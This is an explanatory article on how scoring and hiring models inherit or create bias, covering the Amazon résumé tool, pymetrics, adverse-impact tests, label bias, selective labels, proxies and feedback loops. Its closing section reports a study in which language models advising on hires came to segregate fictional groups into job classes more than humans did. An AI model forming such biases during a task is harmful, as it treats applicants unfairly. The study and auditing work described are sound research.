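# Bias in Learned Evaluators and Automated Selection: Hiring, Aesthetics and Other Judgements Trained on Past Choices

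## What is a learned evaluator, and what counts as bias in one?

A learned evaluator is a model that scores, ranks, or recommends accepting or rejecting candidates or other items, using a standard learned from data. Employers use such models to screen job applicants, and AI developers use them to choose training material and grade other models' outputs. The data an evaluator learns from mostly record how people chose, rated or wrote in the past, and bias in those records can carry over into its scores.

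The best-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned in the 2010s. It rated candidates from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the project based on accounts from five people who knew it. Work began in 2014, and a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. The team trained the models on ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, most of them from men, and taught each model to recognise some 50,000 terms that appeared in past candidates' résumés.

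The word "women's" on a résumé, as in "women's chess club captain", lowered the rating, as did a degree from either of two women's colleges. Skills that most applicants shared, such as knowing common programming languages, counted for little, while verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", raised the rating. The word "women's", the colleges and the verbs are all proxies, features that carry information about group membership even when nobody records the group.

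By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Dastin does not say how it found out. Engineers edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but the models could still sort people by other proxies, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

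Retellings have simplified the case. Castilla, in *AI is reinventing hiring*, writes that Amazon had to scrap the tool after discovering the penalty. Dastin's sources gave a more complicated reason: the models often recommended unqualified people, the results looked almost random, and executives lost hope. The Reuters report also doesn't specify what the models had to predict. It mentions submitted résumés, which are not a record of who got the job. The case therefore shows that a model can learn a skew from a lopsided pool, but it is weak evidence about exactly how that happens.

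### Where the standard comes from

Most of the standards in use come from four kinds of material. The first is past selections. The model learns to predict a historical label, a record of a past choice such as "was hired" or "won", from the features of the person or item. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method used by the hiring vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games. For each job, pymetrics took the gameplay of at least 50 current employees as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. A high score therefore meant that an applicant played like the current employees, who were not necessarily the best people for the job.

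An aesthetic scorer is a model that gives an image a number meant to represent its visual quality or appeal. It usually learns to predict numerical ratings that people have given to images, often the average rating for each image. Averaging hides disagreement, because an image that half the raters mark 2 and half mark 8 has the same target as one that everyone marks 5.

With pairwise preferences, a rater sees two items and picks the better one. The model then fits scores whose difference predicts the choice, commonly through the formula

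$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where s is an item's score. A lead of one point corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. Adding ten points to every score would change none of the predictions, so these scores have no natural zero and no built-in pass mark. Most reward models learn this way. A reward model is a model trained on human preferences whose score then serves to train, steer or filter another model.

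General text is the source least tied to the task. A language-model judge is a language model that a user prompts to grade or compare candidates, texts, images or designs, and it can do this even if nobody has collected judgements for that task. Its standard comes partly from the criteria in the prompt and partly from what the training text associated with good and bad work. Developers usually add preference training, so in practice the standard tends to reflect both general text and preference data.

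### What people do with the score

The effect of a scoring error depends on how the score is used. Some systems select everyone above a fixed threshold. pymetrics, for example, scored candidates between 0 and 1 and recommended everyone above 0.5. Others rank candidates and take the top ten, however good or poor the field. An evaluator that marks everyone down by the same amount changes who passes a fixed threshold but not how candidates rank. An error that affects only one group changes both.

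*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a mathematical model of chains of fallible judges, compares ranking candidates with accepting those who clear a fixed bar. With 100 candidates for 10 places and a pool whose average quality drifted unnoticed, ranking achieved 0.96 of the quality that an all-knowing selector would have obtained. The figure for a bar fixed in advance fell from 0.85 to 0.64, mostly because places stayed empty. The fixed bar does better when a weak field should lead to fewer appointments.

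The other two uses are less visible to the people they affect. A developer can score a large collection of images or documents and train the next model only on those that score high enough. A developer can also use the score to steer another model directly, either by training that model to raise the score or through best-of-n selection, which means producing or collecting n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Part of that candidate's lead tends to come from a scoring error in its favour.

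### Bias and noise

Suppose a candidate's work deserves 70 out of 100, and an evaluator scores it four times, giving 66, 71, 64 and 67. The average is 67. The shortfall of 3 is an estimate of bias, and the scatter around 67 is noise. Noise is error that varies by chance from one judgement to the next, and averaging repeated judgements reduces it. If single scores have a standard deviation of 4, the average of sixteen has a standard deviation of 1. Bias is error in the same direction for a group or a kind of item. If the evaluator takes 3 points off everyone from one region, averaging more scores won't restore those points.

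Many learned evaluators give the same input the same score every time, as the pymetrics models did, so rerunning them and averaging the scores does not reduce error. Haphazard errors can still average out across many different applicants, but a systematic bias against a group will remain.

Adding evaluators is the obvious remedy, and how much it achieves depends on what they share. Arbuzov uses the term bias correlation for the degree to which the individual leanings of evaluators who sit together point the same way, from 0 to 1. If k evaluators average their scores and their bias correlation is ρ, they remove bias only as well as

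$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent evaluators would. For twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 this gives 12/10.9, or about 1.1. Their noise meanwhile falls to 0.29 of one judge's, since independent noise shrinks with the square root of twelve. The panel's verdicts become far steadier and stay almost as biased as one member's. A lean that every available judge holds does not shrink at all. The 0.9 is an illustrative value, not a measurement, though judges with similar training have an obvious way of getting there. The same worry arises across employers under algorithmic monoculture, the term Bommasani and colleagues use when many decision-makers depend on one model or on close relatives of it.

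Some psychologists use "bias" only for a lean that all judges share. They count one judge's personal lean as a form of noise, because such leans cancel out across many judges. Arbuzov counts both as bias. This convention is more useful when a single model scores every applicant, because there are no other judges to cancel out the model's lean.

### When a score can be wrong

Defining bias as a kind of error assumes there is a correct answer to compare a judgement against. In hiring, that answer is, at least in principle, how well the person does the job. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, issued guidelines on selection procedures in 1978. The guidelines (EEOC, 2024) accept several ways of showing that a procedure is valid, including data that tie scores to important elements of job performance. Under the guidelines, evidence good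 enough for a pass/fail screen may be too weak to justify ranking people by the same score.

A checkable outcome also allows a test for bias against a group. If two groups have equal average quality and a model adds b to one group's scores and subtracts b from the other's, a disfavoured candidate needs an unbiased score 2b higher than a favoured candidate's to clear the same bar. Among candidates who just clear it, those from the disfavoured group should therefore do better in the job. Arbuzov gives the difference in their true quality as 2bλ, where λ, the reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality rather than noise. In one of his calculations, the typical candidate has a 5% chance of success, the selector takes the top 10%, and b is 0.7 on a log-odds scale. The disfavoured group's admitted members then succeed 34% of the time, compared with 18% for the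 favoured group's.

Economists call this the outcome test. If the groups differ in average quality, the people at the bar will differ even under an unbiased score. The test is also limited to people who were selected, because nobody knows how the rejected would have done. This problem, known as selective labels, makes wrongful rejections the hardest errors to count, although they are the ones applicants care about most.

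No later event shows whether a judgement of beauty was right. An aesthetic scorer makes a plain error if it fails to predict the ratings of the people who supplied its training data. But it can predict those ratings perfectly and still misjudge what other people like, if the raters were few or very similar. The scorer can therefore be wrong only relative to a specified population, which someone has to choose. Expert panels don't solve this problem, because when two panels disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one erred. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees. Arbuzov cites the result that one committee did not accept about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021).

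A matched-pair test can detect bias without a correct score to compare against. It changes one attribute, such as the name on a résumé or the skin tone in a portrait, keeps everything else fixed and compares the scores. If the attribute should be irrelevant but changing it shifts the scores in a consistent direction, the evaluator is biased. People still have to decide which attributes should be irrelevant.

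### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Employers and regulators often begin with a simpler measure than error, the selection rate, which is the number of people selected from a group divided by the number who applied. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, EEOC guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines add that a smaller gap may also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and that a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

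Bommasani and colleagues turn this into a two-part definition that suits large audits: adverse impact exists when the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is also statistically significant. For the second part they use a two-sample z-test. With selection rates s₁ (the group of interest) and s₂ (the most selected group), and n₁ and n₂ applicants,

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}, \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{s_1 n_1 + s_2 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

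Here p̂ is the selection rate for the two groups combined. The result is negative when the group of interest has the lower selection rate, and the threshold of 1.96 applies to its absolute value. If the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce an absolute value of at least 1.96 about one time in twenty.

In an invented example, 200 people from group A apply for a job and 120 pass, while 100 from group B apply and 45 pass. The pass rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio is 0.75. The pooled rate is 165/300, or 0.55, and the denominator of z is about 0.061, so z is −0.15/0.061, or about −2.5. Both conditions hold, so the job shows adverse impact. With 40 and 20 applicants and the same pass rates, the impact ratio would still be 0.75, but z would be only about −1.1, too small to rule out chance.

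Large samples produce the opposite mismatch. Across all pymetrics applications, Bommasani and colleagues found selection rates of 52.5% for Black and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. With roughly 120,000 Black and 480,000 White applicants, z is around −36, too large a difference to attribute to chance, yet the pooled ratio passes the four-fifths test. Pooling can also hide wide gaps in particular jobs, so the test should be applied to each job separately.

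The rule's official standing is in doubt. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a plan to rescind the guidelines, but notes that the statutory ban on unjustified disparate impact remains in force. The impact ratio is useful whether or not the guidelines are rescinded, though it does not measure error. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to check whether the score is valid.

### Why the tests of fairness conflict

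An evaluator with equal error rates across groups can still fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A would do the job well, but only 30 of 100 in group B would (these shares are the base rates). A model recommends 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones in each group. It therefore recommends 56 people from group A (48 suitable and 8 unsuitable) and 38 from group B (24 suitable and 14 unsuitable). The impact ratio is 38/56, or about 0.68, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8. A recommendation is also a weaker sign of suitability in group B, where 63% of those recommended would do well, compared with 86% in group A.

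An employer could lower the cutoff for B until the selection rates match, but the model would then pass a larger share of B's unsuitable applicants than of A's. When base rates differ, selection rates and error rates can both be equal only if the model passes suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, which makes its recommendations uninformative. Equal selection rates, equal error rates and equally accurate scores cannot all hold when base rates differ. Better engineering does not remove this conflict, because even a flawless model, with equal error rates and equally trustworthy recommendations, would select 60% of A's applicants and 30% of B's.

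Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most for a given use, usually without knowing the base rates. In hiring, the base rates are hard to know because employers see only how the people they hired perform, a problem called selective labels. For beauty scores, base rates exist only relative to the raters the developer chose.

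## How does a skew in past selections become a skew in the scores?

A skew can enter the scores when a developer chooses the label, gathers outcomes, picks examples for comparison, fits one model to groups of different sizes, or deletes a sensitive attribute but leaves its proxies in place. The employer's cutoff can then turn a small gap in scores into a large gap in selection rates. A model trained on biased choices can treat the disfavoured group better or worse than the people who made those choices did, depending on the conditions.

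### The label records a choice

A model that predicts "was hired" with perfect accuracy has learned the recruiters' standard, including anything they wrongly held against an applicant. Training on more of their decisions only makes a model match that standard more closely. Testing the model on past decisions held back from training won't expose the problem, because those decisions have the same skew.

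Labels that record what happened later can also fail, though they look safer. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that US health systems used to find patients for programmes offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover roughly 200 million people a year. The programmes were meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the tool to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

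The researchers compared the scores with both cost and illness, using the insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses but cost only 12% more. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients because of unequal access to care, and a model of spending learned that difference. Correcting the difference would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

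*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that label bias, a systematic error in the label itself, undermines the common advice to give a model every available feature. Suppose a court wants to predict crime but has data only on arrests. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably offended less, because fewer offences there lead to the same number of arrests. But living there also predicts future arrests, so a model trained on arrests assigns that person a higher risk, and including the neighbourhood makes its predictions of crime worse even though its predictions of arrests improve.

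Their rule is to leave out a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it correlates with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. A developer can calculate the first correlation but usually has to argue for the second, because nobody has recorded the true outcome. An employer that uses promotions or supervisors' ratings as the label instead of "was hired" has the same difficulty, since those are also people's judgements.

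### Outcomes are missing for the rejected

Selective labels affect training data as well as tests for bias. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to find out whether that defendant would fail to return. The missing outcomes are not random, because judges release people who seem safe, partly based on information that isn't in the file.

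What the developer does about the gap can decide which group benefits. Take an invented case in which applicants from groups A and B have identical résumés. Interviews let a manager sort each group into equal thirds, whose chances of doing the job well are 80%, 60% and 40%, but nobody records these impressions. The manager hires the top two thirds of A and, holding B to a higher standard, only the top third of B. On average, applicants in both groups have a 60% chance of doing well. A developer who knows each person's group could train any of these models:

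| What the model predicts | Who is in the training data | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was hired | All applicants | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Was hired and did well (everyone else counts as a failure) | All applicants | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Did well | People hired | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The same manager made the decisions behind every row. A model of performance among the people hired favours B, because the manager hired only the most impressive members of B. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this bias reversal. They prove for a general case that the more biased the decision-maker is against a group, the more a model of outcomes among the people selected favours that group. If the model instead predicts the decision, or counts everyone unselected as a failure, more bias in the decisions makes the scores less favourable to the group.

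Their proof of reversal requires that outcomes exist only for the selected, and that the decision-maker holds the group to a different standard and knows something useful that is missing from the data. It also assumes that the outcome is measured without bias, and the health-care scores show how easily that assumption can fail.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the result with records of New York police stops from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. Bias here means searching more Black pedestrians, so a low score is favourable. The researchers left the officers' stated reasons for each stop out of the final model, then discarded some searches to imitate different levels of police bias. As the simulated bias grew, a model that predicted who carried contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. Models that predicted who would be searched, or who would be searched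 and found with contraband, placed more of them there. The effect can therefore be sizeable with realistic data, but because the researchers built the biased selection themselves, the simulation is not evidence of how often the conditions hold.

Reversal does not make the scores correct either. In the invented case both groups deserve 0.60, so the model overrates A by 0.10 and B by 0.20. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares the profits of two firms, one using a model that predicts qualification from data on past hires and the other using a model that predicts the manager's decisions. The first firm earns more up to some level of prejudice, and the second earns more beyond it. A very prejudiced manager hires so few people from the disfavoured group, and such exceptional ones, that their results are a poor guide to the rest of the group.

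Standard corrections for the missing outcomes of rejected people give extra weight to selected people who resemble them, so they work only if everyone had some chance of selection. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely a reasonable assumption, because the people whom experts find easy to reject never appear in the labelled data. For example, if no recruiter has ever hired an applicant without a degree, reweighting cannot show how such applicants would perform.

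Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether a model would choose better than people do. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. It starts with defendants whom lenient judges released, because the court knows what they did after release. The model picks some of them to detain until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and researchers compare the remaining failures with that judge's.

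Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, made this kind of comparison with data on 758,027 defendants in New York City, where cases were assigned to judges almost at random. Stricter judges had a jailing rate 13.0 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth of judges, and cut failures to appear in court by 18.7%. Jailing defendants in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same cut while raising the jailing rate by only 6.3 points.

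Without that kind of variation, the answer depends more on assumptions. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), when decision-makers saw information that the model lacks, the data generally narrow the model's accuracy and fairness only to a range. To get a single figure, the analyst has to assume that selection was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features, and that every kind of person had a real chance of being selected.

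### The examples chosen for comparison

A classifier learns what separates its positive examples from its negative ones, so the choice of negatives matters as much as the choice of positives. To train a client's model, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones, and both choices raise questions. According to Bommasani and colleagues, a client influenced its model mainly by choosing those employees.

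Being a current employee is a historical label that puts excellent and mediocre staff in the same class. The random profiles count as negatives, even though some belong to people who would have done the job well. Neither class contains people known to have done the job badly, so the model has no direct way to learn what separates good performance from poor.

Changing the comparison class can reverse a classifier's recommendations, as an invented example shows. Suppose 60% of a firm's employees respond quickly in one of the games, compared with 30% of the database, and nobody has measured how well the employees work. A classifier that uses only this trait and weights the two groups equally scores a quick player 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67, and a slow player 0.4/(0.4 + 0.7), or 0.36. With pymetrics's cutoff of 0.5, quick players pass and slow ones fail. Suppose instead that the database came mostly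 from applicants for trading jobs, and 70% of the people in it were quick. With the same employees, the scores become 0.46 for quick players and 0.57 for slow ones, so slow players pass and quick ones fail.

If the employees come mostly from one group, any habit more common in that group than in the database can raise a score in the same way. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied pymetrics, told Smith (2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*) that the workforces used for training probably weren't very diverse, but added that the study had no data on this.

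### Small groups are harder to predict

If a group makes up 6% of 50 employees, it supplies only three training examples. Suppose half of all suitable people in every group have some trait. An estimate of that share from three people has a standard error of about 29 percentage points, compared with about 7 for an estimate from the other 47. If the trait predicts good work in the large group but not in the small one, a model trained on everyone together can also keep its average error low by following the large group's pattern.

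Less accurate predictions for one group can change selection rates even when no group's scores are too low on average. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The evidence about each applicant is true quality plus noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the large group and 1 for the small one. A model that accounts for this noise pulls less certain estimates closer to the average, so its predictions vary less for the small group. If applicants pass when their predicted quality is above 1, about 13% of the large group and 8% of the small one pass, an impact ratio of 0.60.

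Which group gains depends on how the evaluator handles noise. If it applies the same threshold to the raw evidence without adjusting for noise, about 19% of the large group passes and 24% of the small one, because the small group's noisier evidence puts more of its members above the threshold. An auditor therefore can't tell from an accuracy gap alone which group gains.

The apparent gap in accuracy may not be real, so *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* advises checking whether it comes from biased labels or biased selection before trying to fix it. Observational data alone cannot show whether the difference lies in the groups or in their labels, so finding the cause may take expert review of the records or an experiment designed for the purpose. If the labels are biased, collecting more of them from the small group would only reproduce the error more precisely.

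### Proxies restore a deleted attribute

Suppose groups A and B each have 500 applicants, of whom 200 are qualified. Past selection panels selected 100 of the qualified applicants in A, 50 of those in B, and nobody unqualified. The selection rates were 20% for A and 10% for B, an impact ratio of 0.50.

A developer now trains a model to predict the panels' choices. The developer deletes the group label but keeps a feature, such as a sport or a turn of phrase, that 80% of A and 20% of B have. The feature has nothing to do with merit, and within each group the panels ignored it.

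| Qualified applicants | From A | From B | Taken from A | Taken from B | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 160 | 40 | 80 | 10 | 90/200 = 0.45 |
| Without the feature | 40 | 160 | 20 | 40 | 60/200 = 0.30 |

The model never receives the group label. It scores qualified people 0.45 if they have the feature and 0.30 if they don't, and these scores accurately predict what the panels would do. If the employer sets a bar at 0.40, the model passes 160 of the 200 qualified people in A and 40 of the 200 in B. The selection rates are then 32% and 8%, and the impact ratio falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

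Most of the disparity comes from the bar. If the employer instead selected each applicant with a probability equal to their score, it would expect to take 84 from A and 66 from B, a ratio of 0.79. With a bar at 0.25, all the qualified applicants would pass and the ratio would be 1. With a bar between the two scores, one person passes and another fails over a difference of 0.15. Keeping the group label would have made the disparity worse in this case. Qualified members of A would score 0.50 and those of B 0.25, so nobody from B would pass a bar at 0.40.

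Deleting group membership from a model's inputs can also do harm, depending on the label the model predicts. When a model predicts outcomes among those selected and favours the group that past selectors disfavoured, deletion may remove that group's advantage. Rambachan and Roth show that if the remaining features reveal group membership perfectly, deletion changes nothing and the model still favours that group. If they reveal it only partly, past bias can shift the gap between groups in either direction. Whether a proxy helps or hurts a group therefore depends on the label, so looking for suspicious features is a poor substitute for checking what the model predicts.

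Proxies don't have to look like group markers. The pymetrics games used no names, photographs or résumés, and the company tried to remove bias from each model, yet some models still had an adverse impact on Black or Asian applicants. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games stands in for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having players pump up balloons that may burst. She pointed out that caution may mean something different for a person living near the poverty line than for someone who has never missed a meal.

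### A stricter bar widens the gap

Proxies and biased labels often produce only a small difference between groups' average scores. Its effect depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and bias has lowered every score in group B by 0.2 standard deviations.

| Bar, relative to A's mean | A passing | B passing | Impact ratio |
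|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below | 84.1% | 78.8% | 0.94 |
| At the mean | 50.0% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| One standard deviation above | 15.9% | 11.5% | 0.73 |
| Two standard deviations above | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.61 |

The shift is the same in every row, but the evaluator clears the four-fifths threshold of 0.8 with a bar at A's mean and fails it with a bar one standard deviation higher. The tail of a normal distribution thins out faster further from the mean, so at a higher bar the same shift removes a larger share of the people who would have passed. An audit of a screener that recommends half its applicants is therefore weak evidence about the same scores when a recruiter interviews only the top 2%. Rejection rates move closer together as the bar rises, and at the highest bar they are almost equal because nearly everyone in both groups fails.

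### When a model is fairer than the people it learned from

The proxy example assumed that the model could learn only from the panels' preferences. Cowgill (2020) argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that inconsistent recruiters can provide better evidence. A good mood or a different colleague on duty sometimes leads a biased recruiter to interview a candidate whom the bias would normally exclude. That candidate's result then enters the data, much as it would in a small experiment.

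In Cowgill's model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a favoured type of candidate, who passes the interview with probability p₀, and a disfavoured type, who passes with a higher probability p₁. The recruiter picks the disfavoured type only a fraction q of the time, at most half. The developer trains a model to predict who was interviewed and passed, counting everyone else as a failure. Its scores settle at qp₁ for the disfavoured type and (1 − q)p₀ for the favoured type. It therefore picks the better, disfavoured type when

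$$q\,p_1 > (1-q)\,p_0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{p_0}{p_0+p_1}$$

Suppose the disfavoured type passes 60% of interviews and the favoured type 20%. The model then picks the disfavoured type only if q, the share of the time recruiters chose that type, is above 0.25. If q was 0.3, the disfavoured type scores 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the favoured type 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the model always picks the disfavoured type. If q was 0.2, the scores are 0.12 and 0.16, and the model never picks it. The second outcome is worse than leaving the recruiters in charge, because they still chose the better candidate 20% of the time. If there is no noise in the recruiters' choices, the model copies their bias.

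When the difference in quality is large, a little noise is enough to reveal it. If the favoured type passed 50% of the time instead of 20%, the threshold would rise to about 0.45. If the two types were equally good, the threshold would be 0.5, and the model would follow any lean in the recruiters' choices. The mechanism can therefore help people whom past selectors badly underestimated, but not those who are only as good as their rivals, such as the qualified applicants in group B in the proxy example.

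Even when the model picks the right type, it underestimates the disfavoured type's advantage unless recruiters chose at random. Biased grading can prevent the model from picking the right type at all. Suppose the disfavoured type passes at rate p₁ and the favoured type at rate p₀, but interviewers credit the disfavoured type with only a fraction g of its successes. The model can then correct the choice only if gp₁ is greater than p₀, however noisy the selection was. With pass rates of 60% and 50%, it cannot do so if the disfavoured type loses more than a sixth of its credit.

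This argument and the one for bias reversal make different assumptions about what decision-makers know. Rambachan and Roth assume that decision-makers have useful information missing from the data, while Cowgill assumes that anything missing is noise, unrelated to the candidate's quality. Rambachan and Roth also compare models trained on more and less biased data, whereas Cowgill compares a model with the recruiters it replaces. Rambachan and Roth prove that, with the kind of training label Cowgill uses, scores become less favourable to a group as past bias against it grows. Such a model can still be fairer than the recruiters, even if fairer data would have made it less harsh on the group.

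The New York bail data provide some evidence for Cowgill's assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a judge would release each defendant, then released defendants in order from most to least likely to be released. These decisions were more accurate than the judges' own by a wide margin, so whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern made their decisions worse on the whole. The result concerns accuracy, however, and a model that imitates a judge keeps any bias that the judge applied consistently.

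Cowgill's evidence from hiring comes from a field experiment at a large company recruiting software engineers. The company trained a model on four years of applications, counting a job offer as success. The model scored about 40,000 new applications and gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these candidates, chosen at random, were guaranteed an interview, while human screeners evaluated the rest as usual. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

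Candidates whom the model chose and the screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates whom both chose. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive on a measure based on lines of code added and deleted. The model also selected more women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral, and the productivity gains came from these less traditional candidates.

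The random assignment makes this strong evidence that a model trained on ordinary, unadjusted records can choose better than experienced screeners, at least for one job at one company. The evidence that noise was the reason is weaker. Cowgill reports that, as the theory predicts, the largest gains came from candidates whom recruiters had rarely picked but had judged inconsistently. However, the section on the role of noise in the 2020 draft has a heading and no text.

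The theory also implies that experts' choices may be worse training data than novices', even if those choices are better on average, because experts tend to be more consistent. A model fits past decisions most closely when they were consistent, so a developer who picks projects by how well the model reproduces past decisions will tend to pass over the noisy, biased settings where it could do the most good.

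## Can repeated selection strengthen a bias or create a new one?

Repeated selection can strengthen an existing bias or create a new one, because an evaluator's decisions supply training data for its successor. The people it selects become new examples, but there is no evidence of how those it rejected would have done, so the data can't correct mistaken rejections.

A gap can grow quickly when the label is the selection decision itself. In the earlier proxy example, qualified applicants scored 0.45 with an irrelevant feature and 0.30 without it, so a bar at 0.40 passed only those with the feature. Suppose another 400 qualified people apply the next year, half of them with the feature, and the model selects among them using that bar. The developer then retrains the model on both years. Past selectors and the model have now chosen 290 of 400 people with the feature and 60 of 400 without it,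 so the scores become 0.725 and 0.15. A bar at 0.25, which removed the disparity before, would now reject everyone without the feature.

A label that records performance avoids this kind of copying, but it exists only for the people selected. An employer that overrates a group keeps hiring from it and corrects the mistake when the results disappoint, but an employer that underrates a group stops hiring from it and so gets no new results to correct the mistake. Organisation researchers call this the hot stove effect, and it can also occur when a committee picks its own successors.

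Human recruiters are inconsistent, as Cowgill describes, so they sometimes accidentally select a disfavoured candidate, which interrupts the feedback loop. A model that always gives the same application the same score doesn't make these accidental exceptions, so its decisions may be worse training data than the recruiters' were.

### One failed hire can be enough

A new bias can also start from chance alone. Suppose people from groups A and B each succeed with probability 0.5. An employer hires one person from each group, then always hires from the group with the higher success rate so far, choosing at random when the rates are equal.

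| First hire from A | First hire from B | Share of runs | What the employer does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | 25% | Hires only from A, for good |
| Fails | Succeeds | 25% | Hires only from B, for good |
| Fails | Fails | 25% | Hires from either until someone succeeds, then only from that person's group |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 25% | Hires from either, and the lead can change hands |

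In the first row, A's record contains a success, so its rate can never fall to zero, and B's rate stays at zero because nobody from B is hired again. A single failed hire therefore shuts one group out permanently in half of all runs. Including the runs in which both first hires fail, at least three-quarters of runs end in a permanent lock-out.

The employer has no reason to notice, because half of its hires succeed whichever group they come from. If B's true success rate were 0.7 and A's 0.5, the employer would still drop B after one bad hire in 15% of runs, and would then get a 50% success rate when it could have had 70%. Hiring three people from each group at the start reduces this risk. If the groups are equally good, the chance that one has no successes and the other has at least one is 22%, compared with 50% after one hire from each. A group with one success in three could still fall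 behind for a long time.

### Language models as hiring consultants

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested whether language models develop new biases this way. They adapted a psychology experiment in which the player advises the mayor of a fictional city on hiring. The residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the player sees a vacancy and one applicant from each village, recommends one of them, and learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

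The 20 jobs fall into four classes, according to how warm and how competent people expect the workers to be. Doctors are in the high-warmth, high-competence class, for example, and janitors are low on both. The researchers measured segregation with a stratification index, which for four job classes is

$$\text{SI} = 2 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g} H(p_g), \qquad H(p_g) = -\sum_{j} p_{g,j}\log_2 p_{g,j}$$

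where $p_{g,j}$ is the share of group g's hires that are in job class j. The researchers averaged the index over 30 runs for each model and type of prompt. It is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes, 1 if each group's hires are split equally between two classes, and 2 if each group has only one class. Random assignment scores about 0.25, because ten or so hires per group rarely come out perfectly even.

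Human players scored 0.84, while the leading models in the study averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to the human level, at 0.89 with written reasoning. The other leading models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. These models are now old, but current ones may not do better. Within each family, newer and larger models segregated the groups more than their predecessors, even though they did better on a standard test of bias in single answers.

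Most of this segregation seems to have developed during the game. The jobs each village received varied about as much from run to run for the models as for people, which would be unlikely if the models had started with fixed associations with the names. Wu and colleagues also gave most of the models isolated vacancies with no feedback, pooling 400 choices for each model and type of prompt. The index was between 0.03 and 0.23, which they compared with the random baseline of 0.25. That baseline is too high for this comparison because it comes from runs of only 40 choices. With 400 choices spread evenly over the groups, chance alone would give roughly 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest of these scores, also repeated its assignments most consistently across runs, so it may have had some initial bias. When the researchers used real racial groups and stereotyped jobs instead, GPT-4o and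 Gemini repeated similar assignments in run after run, which suggests they were mostly drawing on existing associations.

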